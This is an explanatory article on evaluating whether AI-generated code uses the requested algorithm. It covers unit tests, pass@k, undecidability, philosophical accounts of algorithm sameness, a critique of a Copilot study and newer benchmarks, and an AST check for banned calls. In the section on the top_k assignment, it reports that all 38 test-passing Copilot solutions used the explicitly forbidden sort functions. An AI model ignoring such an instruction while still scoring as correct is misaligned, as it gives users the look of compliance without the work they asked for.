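# Checking whether AI-generated code uses the requested algorithm

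## Why passing tests does not show which algorithm was used

Code assistants use large language models to turn requests in ordinary language into source code. Developers and researchers usually judge the code by running it on some inputs and checking that all the outputs are correct. However, some requests specify a method as well as a result, and code can return every right answer without using that method. *Algorithm compliance* means that the code carries out the requested algorithm, whether or not its outputs are correct.

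Take merge sort, a standard way of putting a list in order. It splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the two sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front elements. A programmer who asks for it in Python might get this:

```python
def merge_sort(xs):
    return sorted(xs)
```

or this:

```python
def merge_sort(xs):
    if len(xs) <= 1:
        return list(xs)
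    mid = len(xs) // 2
    left, right = merge_sort(xs[:mid]), merge_sort(xs[mid:])
    out, i, j = [], 0, 0
    while i < len(left) and j < len(right):
        if right[j] < left[i]:
            out.append(right[j])
            j += 1
        else:
            out.append(left[i])
            i += 1
    return out + left[i:] + right[j:]
```

The one-line version is a *library call*, which hands the whole job to a ready-made routine. The longer version carries out the method itself. Both return equal lists when given the same list of ordinary numbers, because a collection of numbers has only one ascending arrangement (equal values can trade places without changing the list), and every correct sorting function has to return it. More tests do not help, because each new test also has only one right answer, and both functions return it.

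"Ordinary" excludes NaN, the "not a number" value that some failed calculations produce. In *Sorting Techniques*, a guide in Python's documentation, Dalke and Hettinger quote the rule that NaN is unordered when compared with any value, including itself, and advise removing it before sorting. The two functions may well order a list containing NaN differently, but such a list has no correct order to test against.

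Sorting records can distinguish some algorithms that return identical results on bare numbers. Dalke and Hettinger sort the list (red, 1), (blue, 1), (red, 2), (blue, 2) by colour alone, so records of the same colour tie. A *stable* sort leaves tied records in their original order. Python guarantees that its built-in sort is stable, so it returns blue 1, blue 2, red 1, red 2. The hand-written merge sort, adapted to compare only colours, returns the same list because it takes the element from the left half on a tie. Selection sort, which repeatedly swaps the smallest remaining element into place, moves red 1 to the end on its second swap and returns blue 1, blue 2, red 2, red 1.

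So this test catches selection sort, but it cannot distinguish the two functions above from each other, or from insertion sort or bubble sort, which are also stable in their usual forms. When tied records must keep their order, each input again has exactly one correct output, and every stable sort returns it.

Whether the one-line version uses "the wrong algorithm" depends partly on the input. Python's source notes describe the built-in sort as an "adaptive, stable, natural mergesort". According to Real Python's *Timsort*, the routine, named after its designer Tim Peters, scans the list for runs that are already in order, uses insertion sort to extend any run shorter than a minimum length (typically 32 to 64 elements), and merges the runs. Peters (2021), in *Switch to Munro & Wild "powersort" merge strategy*, replaced the rule for choosing which runs to merge first. On a long shuffled list,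 a programmer who asked for merge sort and got `sorted(xs)` does get a kind of merge sort, though the sorting code is Python's own. On a shuffled list of ten numbers, a natural size for a unit test, the same call uses only insertion sort.

Whether the one-line function counts as merge sort depends on whether the request is about the steps the machine performs or the steps written out in the submitted code. Someone who asks an assistant to *write* merge sort presumably means the steps in the code, in which case the function fails. But the request can be interpreted either way, so an evaluator has to choose which interpretation to apply.

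### What the usual measures record

A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. *Functional correctness* means that the program returns the right output for every input. Nobody can try every input, so evaluators use a set of unit tests instead. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) describes running test cases as the dominant way to evaluate generated code. For example, *CodeEval* (2026) scores a solution by the share of tests it passes and allows 60 seconds per solution. *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting* (2026) is stricter, counting a Python solution as correct only if it passes all the small tests and 100 large ones within 120 seconds. The one-line `merge_sort` would do well under either rule, and probably better than the hand-written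 version, because the built-in sort is faster.

Because language models produce different code on different attempts, evaluators often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled solutions passes the tests. The usual estimate draws *n* samples, counts the *c* that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten samples of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The formula contains no term for the method. If all ten samples call `sorted`, pass@1 is a perfect 1 and not one of them has written a merge sort.

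Researchers have also criticized tests for other reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, notes that test cases may miss edge cases. *SAFuzz* (2026) found that an average of 21% of the tests per problem from ChatUniTest, which generates unit tests with a language model, were invalid, and that its tests failed to capture timeouts, memory overflows and mismatches in algorithmic complexity. Better tests could fix these problems, but even tests that correctly checked the output for every possible list would not show whether the code used merge sort.

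An evaluator has to look at something other than outputs to tell which algorithm a program uses. *Static analysis* examines code without running it. Static analysis tools often search the *syntax tree*, which represents the program's grammatical structure, for features such as a call to `sorted` or a function that calls itself. *Dynamic analysis* examines what a program does while it runs, and often records an *execution trace*, the sequence of values or operations produced on a given input.

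Sorting is an easy example of the dynamic approach. Dalke and Hettinger note that Python's sort routines compare objects with the `<` operator, which programmers can redefine, so a tester can pass in objects that log every comparison. According to Python's source notes, the built-in sort needs at least N − 1 comparisons for N elements, or seven for a list of eight. The hand-written merge sort makes at least twelve on eight elements, four in each of its three rounds of merging. On a list that is already in order, the two sorts produce the same output but different logs.

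Some structural checks are shallower. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* observes that the programmatic checks common in tests of instruction following cover features such as a function's signature, its name and its use of a framework's conventions. A function can pass all of these checks without computing the answer itself. For example, it may have the right name and parameters but contain only `return sorted(xs)`.

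A *two-stage check* combines both kinds of evidence by running the unit tests, then examining which algorithm the passing code uses. The second stage can pass code that does not use the requested algorithm (a *false acceptance*) or fail code that does (a *false rejection*).

### How a request can fix the method

The evaluator's criteria depend on how the programmer phrased the request. Often the programmer only names the algorithm. The evaluator then needs a *reference algorithm*, a textbook or expert version to compare the solution against, and must decide how far the solution may differ from it.

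A programmer may instead describe the steps without naming the algorithm: cut the list in two, treat each half the same way, then merge. The code then has to match the description, which can be stricter than the name. For example, a bottom-up merge sort starts by merging single elements into pairs and never cuts the list in two. Most textbooks would call it merge sort, but it does not follow those instructions.

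Finally, the request may state only time or memory limits that some methods cannot meet. Programmers usually express such limits as *asymptotic complexity*, the way running time or memory grows with input size. Merge sort takes O(n log n) time, roughly proportional to n log n for a list of n elements, while bubble sort takes O(n²) on a shuffled list. For a million elements, that is about twenty million steps versus a trillion. If the request says only "in O(n log n) time", then `sorted(xs)` complies, and measuring running time, as AlgoBench does for contest problems, is a sensible check. If the request allows only a small fixed amount of extra memory, the built-in sort does not comply. According to Python's source notes, it can need a temporary array of N/2 pointers, about four megabytes for a million elements on a 64-bit machine.

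These differences matter to people for various reasons. A student who asks for merge sort in order to study it learns nothing about merging from a library call. An engineer may need merge sort's guarantee of O(n log n) time on every list, because quicksort is fast on most lists but takes quadratic time on some. On a small device, memory use may matter most. A researcher may describe an unfamiliar procedure precisely to test whether a model can turn a description into code, and correct outputs from a different procedure are no evidence that it can.

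In ordinary software, though, the library call is usually the better answer, because other people have tested and tuned it and agreed to maintain it. Python's *Adaptive stable mergesort*, the 2002 proposal for the current built-in sort, argued against keeping the old routine alongside the new one because "one brain-busting sort implementation is quite enough". That reasoning applies even more strongly to a separate copy of merge sort in a payroll program. Penalising every library call makes sense only where the request constrains the method, since elsewhere it would mark down good engineering.

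### What undecidability does and does not rule out

Computability theory shows that no program can decide in general what other programs do, but this does not settle whether a program can decide which algorithm they use.

Two programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs and return the same outputs on those inputs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) classifies this problem as Π⁰₂-complete. That makes it strictly harder than the halting problem, so even a machine that could always tell whether a program halts could not solve it.

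Rice's theorem is a related result about sets of programs. In East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem*, a set "respects equivalence" if, whenever it contains one program, it contains every equivalent program. Under the theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it belongs to such a set, unless the set is empty or contains every program. The programs that sort every list correctly form such a set, so testing can only sample functional correctness, although a proof can still settle a particular case.

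The set of programs that use merge sort does not respect equivalence, because bubble sort and merge sort are equivalent programs but only merge sort belongs to the set. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to it. An oracle for equivalence would not help identify the algorithm either, since it would correctly classify bubble sort, merge sort and `return sorted(xs)` as computing the same function.

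No general procedure can decide whether a sorting function uses merge sort on every input. Take any program P, and write a sorting function that, given a list of n elements, first runs P for n steps. If P has stopped by then, the function uses bubble sort; otherwise it uses merge sort. It sorts every list correctly, and it uses merge sort on all of them exactly when P never halts, which is undecidable. But nobody expects a code assistant to return such a function. An evaluator can watch which branch executes on a single run, and can easily search the code for a direct call to `sorted`. The main difficulty in practice is that the evaluator must first define what counts as merge sort.

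### When two programs are the same algorithm

Computer scientists commonly think of algorithms as a level between programs and functions. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (Yanofsky, 2010) illustrates this with sorting. If Ann and Bob each write a mergesort program, their programs differ in detail but implement the same algorithm. Mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms that compute the same function. On this view, an algorithm is a class of programs that are all "the same" in some suitable sense, and an evaluator checking for mergesort has to determine whether the submitted program belongs to the mergesort class.

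*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no classification of programs settles when two of them implement the same algorithm. One reason it gives is that competent people disagree about particular cases. For example, Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks usually take remainders. Starting from 48 and 18, subtraction produces the pairs (30, 18), (12, 18), (12, 6) and (6, 6), while the other version produces the remainders 12, 6 and 0. The subtraction version is slower but does not require division. These differences are a reason to count the two as different algorithms, yet most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm.

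They think purpose matters more than differences of opinion. Extra memory use may be a detail on a large computer but decisive on a phone. They add that two programs that do much the same internal work but use library calls differently may usefully count as different algorithms for some purposes, "but probably not for all". The student and the payroll programmer can therefore disagree about `sorted(xs)` without either being confused.

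Their most troubling argument applies even when one person is judging sameness for one purpose. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing the pile into small stacks, sorting each by insertion sort, then merging the stacks in pairs. With one paper per stack, this is merge sort, and with all the papers in a single stack, it is insertion sort. A small change in stack size seems like an implementation detail that leaves the algorithm the same. Since sameness should be transitive (if A is the same as B, and B the same as C, then A is the same as C), a chain of such changes would make insertion sort the same algorithm as merge sort. Python's built-in sort, with its minimum run of 32 to 64 elements, is somewhere along that chain.

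Yanofsky had already conceded, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, that whether a program implements a particular algorithm "is really a subjective decision". The 2010 paper answers Blass and colleagues by studying many possible equivalence relations between programs, without recommending one. These range from treating every program as its own algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as the same algorithm.

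Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, object more strongly. They call differing opinions "a weak argument", since people will differ until somebody supplies a precise definition, and they think a relation that captures sameness "to a reasonable degree" is worth having. They propose one for very simple programs on strings of bits, which ignores details such as the numbering of auxiliary registers and the order of adjacent instructions that do not affect each other. This seems right as far as it goes, and a practical checker has to work in roughly this spirit. However, it does not break the chain from insertion sort to merge sort, and even in their tiny language they remain unsure whether replacing a superfluous instruction changes the algorithm.

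In *Execution traces and reduction sequences*, Dowek (2023) identifies an algorithm with a set of execution traces. For example, a program that halves a number until it is odd turns 12 into 6 and then 3. A trace of every small step the machine takes has ten entries, while a trace of only the changes to the number has three. Dowek concludes that one program expresses several algorithms, depending on how finely one observes it. Anyone who compares traces must therefore also choose how much detail to record.

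Doubrovinski defines a distance between programs that compute the same function, instead of deciding whether they use the same algorithm. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and each rule must leave unchanged what *any* program computes. A rule's complexity is the length of its shortest description, and a chain is as complex as its most complex rule. The distance between two programs is the complexity of the simplest chain between them. Programs that differ only in their variable names are close, because renaming variables takes only simple rules. Unfortunately for evaluators, Doubrovinski also proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate these distances even roughly. The distance also doesn't settle whether insertion sort and merge sort count as different algorithms. Because only the most complex rule counts, the two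 are close if any chain between them, however long, uses only simple rules.

Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. He argues that the way computer scientists talk about algorithms does not determine, without arbitrary choices, which mathematical objects the names refer to. In a dispute over merge sort, the logician Yiannis Moschovakis claimed that no state machine describes the algorithm at its natural level of abstraction, and Blass and Gurevich (2002) responded in *Algorithms vs. Machines* with a machine of their own for it.

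Although the boundary is vague, some programs clearly pass and others clearly fail. An evaluator can still fail `return sorted(xs)` when a student asked to see merge sort written out. The rule for unclear cases has to come from the purpose of the request, and the evaluator should state it before looking at the code. A merge sort that switches to insertion sort below sixteen elements fails under "follows the textbook version step by step" but passes under "sorts long lists mainly by merging". Two evaluators who haven't agreed on a rule could report different error rates for the same code, a risk even for the two people who compared Copilot's programs with textbook algorithms by eye.

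## Copilot and the textbook algorithms: unit tests, then two human readers

GitHub Copilot suggests code in a programmer's editor, based on the comments and code already in the file. Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, asked it for textbook algorithms, then checked whether the code worked and whether it used the method they had described. By their standard, a bubble sort or a call to Python's `sorted` fails if they had described selection sort.

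Only half of their study works this way. In the other half, which compares Copilot with students on five programming assignments, they judged correctness by unit tests alone, even for an assignment that banned the built-in sort.

### The prompts and the two trials

The 21 tasks came from *Introduction to Algorithms*, the widely used textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. Eight were sorting algorithms, four were on binary search trees, five were on graphs, and four were on activity selection (choosing as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable).

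They gave Copilot each task as a comment in an otherwise unrelated file. They also gave the files unrelated names, in case Copilot treated a filename as part of the request. This was sensible because a file called `selection_sort.py` would have revealed the algorithm. *The Invisible Lottery* (2026) studies how subtle cues steer the algorithm a model writes. The sorting prompt they quote, for selection sort, describes the steps and never names the algorithm. It therefore cannot support their conclusion that Copilot recognises fundamental algorithms "by their names".

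The researchers submitted each prompt three times and collected up to ten suggestions each time, the most Copilot would show. They repeated this thirty days later, giving each algorithm two trials of up to thirty suggestions. The gap matters because Copilot is a hosted service whose owners can change the model without telling anyone.

### How a suggestion counted as correct

The authors first ran unit tests. Then the first two authors separately compared the algorithm in each solution with reference algorithms from the textbook and from two tutorial websites, W3Schools and GeeksforGeeks. A solution counted as correct only if it passed both stages. The *correct ratio* for an algorithm is the share of suggestions in a trial that counted as correct.

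To measure how well the two readers agreed, the authors used *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Two readers who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the code, so kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of programs on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their usual acceptance rate. If one reader accepts a share *a* of the programs and the other a share *b*, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

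Suppose two readers judge 100 programs and disagree on six, three in each direction. If each accepts 50 programs, p_o is 0.94, p_e is 0.5, and kappa is 0.88. If each accepts 95, p_o is still 0.94, but p_e rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to 0.37. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many programs the readers accepted.

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for the sorting tasks, 0.83 for graphs, and full agreement for search trees and activity selection. These figures are high, but each pools every judgement the two readers made by hand. For sorting, that includes whether Copilot had returned any code and whether the solution was as fast as it could be. Whether Copilot returned code is usually obvious, so agreement on the algorithm alone may have been lower than 0.89.

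The graph figure is lower partly because of a bug. Copilot's graph code assumed that node names were whole numbers, and every later function built on that code inherited the assumption, so the same disagreement over whether this was acceptable kept recurring. The authors eventually accepted the code because it worked in normal use.

Kappa also measures agreement rather than accuracy. If both readers overlook a call to `.sort()` inside a helper function, they agree but are both wrong. The study had no independent labels to check its readers against, so it provides no rate of false acceptance or false rejection for them.

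### Results for the eight sorts

The table shows how many of the three attempts produced any code, and what share of the suggestions passed both stages.

| Algorithm | Attempts with code, first trial | Correct, first trial | Attempts with code, second trial | Correct, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Bucket sort | 3 | 85.71% | 3 | 0% |
| Heap sort | 1 | 0% | 3 | 9.09% |
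| Insertion sort | 3 | 100% | 3 | 100% |
| Merge sort | 3 | 33.34% | 2 | 0% |
| Quick sort | 3 | 16.67% | 3 | 16.67% |
| Radix sort | 1 | 10% | 3 | 0% |
| Selection sort | 3 | 14.28% | 3 | 13.34% |

Insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by sliding each new element into place, was the only algorithm Copilot got right every time. A third of its merge sorts were correct in the first trial and none were in the second.

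The paper reports averages of 51.42% and 34.77% for these results, but both leave out every algorithm for which Copilot produced no correct solution. The first covers seven algorithms, omitting heap sort, and the second covers only four. Over all eight, the averages are 45.0% and 17.4%. For the second trial, the table therefore implies that about one suggestion in six was correct, rather than the one in three implied by the published average. The paper also reports 100% for graphs in the second trial, but that figure covers only the two tasks that Copilot solved. The average over all five is 40%.

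The percentages are also based on few programs. Copilot produced code for radix sort in only one attempt of the first trial, and an attempt gives at most ten suggestions, so the 10% must be one program out of ten. The ten suggestions are not independent tries, because Copilot's lists often contained the same program twice with different variable names or an added comment.

Bubble sort's fall from 100% to 0% looks too large to be chance, and a change to Copilot could explain it. But the table and its caption disagree about what happened in the second trial. The table shows Copilot returning code in all three attempts, while the caption gives this case as an example of Copilot returning nothing.

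Bucket sort distributes the values into ranges, or buckets, then sorts each bucket. Some of the second-trial suggestions called a quick sort function that did not exist in the file, so they would crash when they reached the call. If the function had existed, the readers would have had a harder decision, because bucket sort does not specify how to sort each bucket. Calling another sort on each bucket is quite different from calling it on the whole list.

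### The selection-sort dispute

The two readers disagreed about which solutions counted as selection sort. The prompt was to create two lists named `sorted` and `unsorted`, then repeatedly find the smallest element of the unsorted list, "putting it at the beginning of the sorted list". The second author accepted only solutions that followed this description, which mainly meant those that created the two lists. On review, the first and third authors pointed out that other solutions implemented selection sort differently. After discussion, the team accepted those too.

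The usual version of selection sort needs only one list:

```python
def selection_sort(xs):
    for i in range(len(xs)):
        m = i
        for j in range(i + 1, len(xs)):
            if xs[j] < xs[m]:
                m = j
        xs[i], xs[m] = xs[m], xs[i]
    return xs
```

After each pass, the front of `xs` is sorted and the rest is not, so the two parts of this one list serve as the prompt's two lists. The second author would have rejected this program, but the other two would have accepted it.

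The stricter reading has some merit, because Copilot had only the description to go on, and a test of whether a tool can turn a description into code should check whether the code follows it. But the stated procedure was to compare solutions with reference algorithms, and a rule that rejects the usual version of selection sort is hard to reconcile with that. The procedure contains two standards, since the readers check whether the solution "follows the description" by comparing it with a textbook version. The two standards presumably led to the same result for most tasks, but they conflicted in this case.

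The strict reading has a worse problem, which becomes clear when someone writes out the prompt literally:

```python
def literal_sort(xs):
    sorted, unsorted = [], list(xs)
    while unsorted:
        smallest = min(unsorted)
        unsorted.remove(smallest)
        sorted.insert(0, smallest)
    return sorted
```

Given 3, 1, 2, this function returns 3, 2, 1. It removes the elements in ascending order but puts each one in front of the last, so the result is backwards. The prompt mentions ascending order, and the unit tests presumably expected it. If so, a program that obeyed every word would have failed the first stage, and every program that reached the second author had already departed from the description. The two lists were a sign of compliance that the second author chose, and not the whole description. (The prompt's wording suits the one-list version, where the smallest element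 goes to the beginning of the *unsorted* part.)

The published ratios for selection sort, 14.28% and 13.34%, are based on the more lenient rule. The strict rule would have given the same or lower ratios, but the paper does not report the difference.

Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, tested what happens when a description contains a mistake of this kind. They gave two models the names and descriptions of six less familiar algorithms, and varied whether the name and the description were correct. When the description was correct, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B produced the right output 85–92% of the time, whether the name was right, wrong, invented or missing. When the name was right but one rule in the description was altered, its average fell to 13%, although it stayed at 75% for one of the six algorithms.

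The authors conclude that the model followed the faulty description rather than falling back on the algorithm it was supposed to write. They scored only outputs, so some failures could be muddled mixtures of the two. Still, a model that behaves like this might well respond to the selection-sort prompt with `literal_sort`, and an evaluator would then mark it wrong for following the prompt.

### A quick sort that did not sort

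Quick sort picks one element as a *pivot*, gathers the smaller elements on one side and the larger ones on the other, and treats each side in the same way. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues print one suggestion that does exactly this. They contrast it with another, which in condensed form looks like this:

```python
def quick_sort(xs):
    left, right = xs[0::2], xs[1::2]
    left.sort()
    right.sort()
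    return left + right
```

The function puts alternate elements in two lists, sorts each list with Python's built-in method, and joins them. The split depends only on the elements' positions, not their values, though the paper calls it random. Given the sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, the function returns 1, 3, 2, 4.

It returns the right answer only if nothing in the first list is larger than anything in the second. For eight different numbers in random order, that happens one time in 70, so even a couple of ordinary unit tests would almost certainly catch it. A reader would also reject it, because it has no pivot and the built-in method does all the sorting. This example does not show why the second stage is necessary.

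A small repair turns it into a much better example:

```python
def quick_sort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    low = [x for x in rest if x <= pivot]
    high = [x for x in rest if x > pivot]
    return sorted(low) + [pivot] + sorted(high)
```

This version passes every test on ordinary numbers. It picks a pivot and divides the list around it, but only once, then sorts both sides with the built-in sort. Most people who asked to see quick sort written out would probably reject it, since repeated division is the main idea of the algorithm. A hurried reader who spotted the pivot and the two lists might accept it.

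### What the correct ratio leaves out

Moradi Dakhel and colleagues report the share of all Copilot's suggestions that both pass the unit tests and use the requested algorithm. The paper does not give the number that pass the tests, so readers cannot calculate what share of the passing suggestions used the wrong algorithm.

One in six of the quick sort suggestions was correct in each trial, but the published 16.67% does not show whether the other five failed to work or used the wrong method. If they did not work, then every working program was a genuine quick sort, and the second stage added nothing. If they all called `sorted`, then unit tests alone would have accepted all six, though five used the wrong method. Bubble sort's 0% in the second trial is just as unclear, because the suggestions could have been broken bubble sorts or working calls to `sorted`.

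The researchers must have had T at some point, because they ran the tests first. One extra column in the results table would have shown how many false acceptances the human readers prevented. The study makes a convincing case that the second stage is needed in principle, but it doesn't measure how much that stage changed the results.

The judgements behind the ratio also varied in strictness. The researchers accepted graph code that failed when a node's name was a letter. For activity selection, they asked for a function that compares two activities and said that Copilot "implemented the description correctly", but criticised the function for failing when its inputs were not activities, which the prompt they quoted did not ask it to handle. Its correct ratio was 9.52% in the first trial and 0% in the second. Many of these solutions seem to have used a sound method and failed only because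 they lacked a type check.

A similar drift occurred when the readers judged whether solutions were *optimal*. The paper defines this in terms of time complexity and says that the halting problem prevents writing a program to check it. The halting problem only rules out a checker that works for every program, and timing a handful of sorting functions on longer and longer lists would still have been informative. For graphs, however, the paper counts a list comprehension, a compact Python way to build a list, as optimal because it runs faster than an ordinary loop. That is a constant-factor saving and leaves the complexity unchanged. High agreement between two readers does not prevent this, since both can drift from the definition in the same way.

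Human readers have advantages over simple automatic checks. When asked for either breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, or depth-first search, which follows each path to its end before backing up, Copilot wrote both. In one of the search-tree tasks, it added functions that the main function never called. A person can see which code runs and ignore the rest, while a tool that searches the file for signs of an algorithm could easily find the wrong one.

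People can also recognise the same algorithm in very different code. To show how consistent Copilot's suggestions were, the researchers compared the syntax trees of accepted solutions, ignoring variable and function names. On a scale from 0 to 1, accepted insertion sorts from the two trials had an average similarity of 0.99. Accepted selection sorts averaged 0.63, and accepted solutions for finding the reachable points of a graph averaged 0.076. A checker that required close resemblance to one reference would have rejected many programs that the readers accepted, so a tool that recognises sorts automatically needs a better criterion than overall resemblance.

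### Textbook algorithms in newer models

OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model that solved 28.8% of the short Python problems in the HumanEval test set. A version of Codex powered Copilot at the time. Much stronger models overtook it years ago, so the percentages in the Copilot study are results for an outdated tool. Repeating the two-stage procedure with current models would be useful. In several later studies, researchers asked newer models for textbook algorithms but checked the results differently.

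Beer, Feix and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Code and Test-Code generated by Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and a later version of Copilot for twelve algorithms, including merge sort and quick sort. They generated 50 programs per algorithm with each tool in each language, Java and Python. ChatGPT's code was correct 89.33% of the time in Java and 79.17% in Python, compared with 75.50% and 62.50% for Copilot. These percentages exclude programs that would not compile or run, which they regenerated.

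"Correct" here means only that the program passed the unit tests, so a correct program may not use the requested algorithm. Binary search, for example, finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. The Python prompt for it asks for a class named `BinarySearch` with a method that takes a number and a list and returns true or false. The line `return x in xs` always gives the right answer, but it checks the elements one after another. Beer and colleagues also named Copilot's files after the algorithms, a cue that the earlier study had removed. That is reasonable if the goal is to help the tool, but it makes the two sets of Copilot results hard to compare.

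Maveli and colleagues used a much broader benchmark, AlgoREval, which names 77 algorithms in 599 problems across seven programming languages. Merge sort, heap sort and radix sort appear in both this benchmark and the Copilot study. They tested 15 small and mid-sized models, none among the strongest available in October 2026. Scores ranged from 12.9% to 88.0%, with gpt-oss-20B scoring highest.

A program passes if it prints the expected output for one fixed input. The sample prompt forbids third-party packages but allows the standard library. In Python, that library includes a sort, so a one-line `merge_sort` that calls this sort would pass.

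The paper also includes some experiments that check more than outputs. One measured the running time of programs for ten graph algorithms on larger and larger graphs, and it mostly grew at the textbook rate. This test can expose a program that is much too slow for the requested algorithm, but it is less helpful for telling apart algorithms with similar growth. Three of the ten, Prim's, Kruskal's and Borůvka's, find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects a network. Their usual efficient versions slow down at nearly the same rate, so a program that used Kruskal's algorithm when asked for Prim's could pass.

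In another, they had GPT-4.1-mini compare programs that different models had written for the same named algorithm. It classified about 80% of 2,215 pairs as using the same approach. They describe the rest as structurally different implementations of one algorithm. That may be right for many of them, but nobody compared the programs with a reference. If two programs use different algorithms, at least one of them does not use the requested one, but these figures cannot show how often that happened.

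*AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Hired competitive programmers wrote over 3,000 problems, each meant to require exactly one algorithm, and the prompts explicitly told the model which one to use. If the problems work as intended, a right answer is some evidence that the model used the right method. But the study scored the final answer. An analysis of errors found that some models set up a correct algorithm and then abandoned it for another, but it covered only responses with wrong answers. A model that ignored the instruction and reached the right answer another way would have counted as a success.

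*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) identifies which sorting algorithm a model has written, but its prompts allow any that doesn't use `sorted()`, so there is no requested algorithm to compare the code against.

Among these newer papers, a further experiment by Maveli and colleagues comes closest to the Copilot study's second stage. They used a language model to classify the technique in programs written for existing benchmarks, such as HumanEval, and to predict from each problem which technique to expect. The two labels matched for 80.6% of programs on the easier benchmarks and 61.0% on LiveCodeBench, a harder one. Most of these problems do not require a particular technique, so a mismatch may only mean that the program used another acceptable one.

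They then repeated the exercise with a second judge. On the easier benchmarks, code from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the expected technique 82.2% of the time according to a Gemini judge and 69.9% according to GPT-4.1. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 77.5% and 53.7%. They attribute the gap to the Gemini judge favouring code from its own model family. Part of the gap could also come from the judges distinguishing between techniques differently, as the two people reading selection sorts did.

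## Rules that forbid or require a library call: the CIFE benchmark

The easiest way to check a program's method automatically is to look for a particular call. If an assignment bans the built-in sort, a short script can search each submission's syntax tree for it. Many coding benchmarks now include rules of this kind. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) has 1,000 Python tasks, with an average of seven requirements each. One requirement is to solve a task "without using any built-in sorting functions". Another is to count characters with Python's `collections` module, which requires a call instead of banning one.

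### A ban that the tests ignored

The half of the Copilot study that compares Copilot with students includes such a ban in the assignment `top_k`, which asks for the *k* largest numbers in a list, in descending order. The assignment permits any sorting algorithm but adds that "you are not allowed to use sort and sorted". It comes from a dataset that Hu, Ahmed and colleagues collected for *Refactory* from an introductory Python course at the National University of Singapore. Each test in the dataset consists of an input file and an expected output file, so the tests cannot show which functions a program calls.

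Using only those tests, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues counted 38 of Copilot's 50 suggestions as correct, its best result on any of the five assignments. All 38 used the forbidden functions. If the researchers had enforced the ban, Copilot would have scored zero on `top_k`, and its average over the five assignments would have fallen from about 36% to 21%.

Breaking the rule also improved Copilot's score for cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program and which the researchers treat as a sign of how hard the code is to understand. Copilot's correct `top_k` solutions averaged 1.44, and the students' averaged 3.3. Most students obeyed the ban, either by writing their own sort or by repeatedly taking the maximum, and both methods need loops. The researchers note that Copilot did not follow the instruction, but they left its scores unadjusted.

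### Searching for two names

Enforcing the ban would have taken about ten lines of Python:

```python
import ast

def breaks_ban(source, banned=("sort", "sorted")):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call):
            f = node.func
            name = getattr(f, "id", getattr(f, "attr", None))
            if name in banned:
                return True
    return False
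```

The function visits every call in the program and compares its name with the list. It finds both `sorted(xs)` and `xs.sort()`. Unlike a plain text search, it ignores a comment such as "no need for sorted here", because comments are not part of the syntax tree.

It would have caught all 38 of Copilot's solutions. On other programs it does less well:

| How `top_k` puts the numbers in order | Verdict of the check | Did the solver write a sort? |
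|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]` | Reject | No |
| `heapq.nlargest(k, xs)` | Accept | No |
| *k* rounds of `max` and `remove` | Accept | Partly |
| NumPy's `argsort`, read backwards | Accept | No |
| The solver's own insertion sort, named `order` | Accept | Yes |
| The same insertion sort, named `sort` | Reject | Yes |

The `heapq` version relies on Python's standard library for the whole task. In the usual Python implementation, `nlargest` often finishes by calling `sort`, but that call is in the library's source code, not the submission. The version with `max` is selection sort stopped after *k* rounds, with a library call to find each maximum. The check catches `np.sort`, from the numerical library NumPy, only because that function is also named `sort`. It would miss the same function imported under another name, and it would miss `f = sorted` followed by `f(xs)`.

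Whether these count as false acceptances depends on what the ban was for. `heapq.nlargest` is not one of the two functions the assignment names, but a teacher who wanted students to practise sorting probably wouldn't be satisfied with it.

The last row of the table is a false rejection under any interpretation, since the assignment explicitly allows a hand-written sort. Renaming the helper from `sort` to `order` makes the program pass without changing what it does. Test code can also cause a false rejection. If the file ends by comparing the result of `top_k` with `sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]`, the check finds the forbidden call, although `top_k` never uses it.

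A more careful check would first list the functions that the program defines, then ignore calls to them. Such a check is easy to get slightly wrong. One of the 29 syntax-tree checks in *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) raised false security warnings about model-written control programs because it missed names defined inside nested helper functions.

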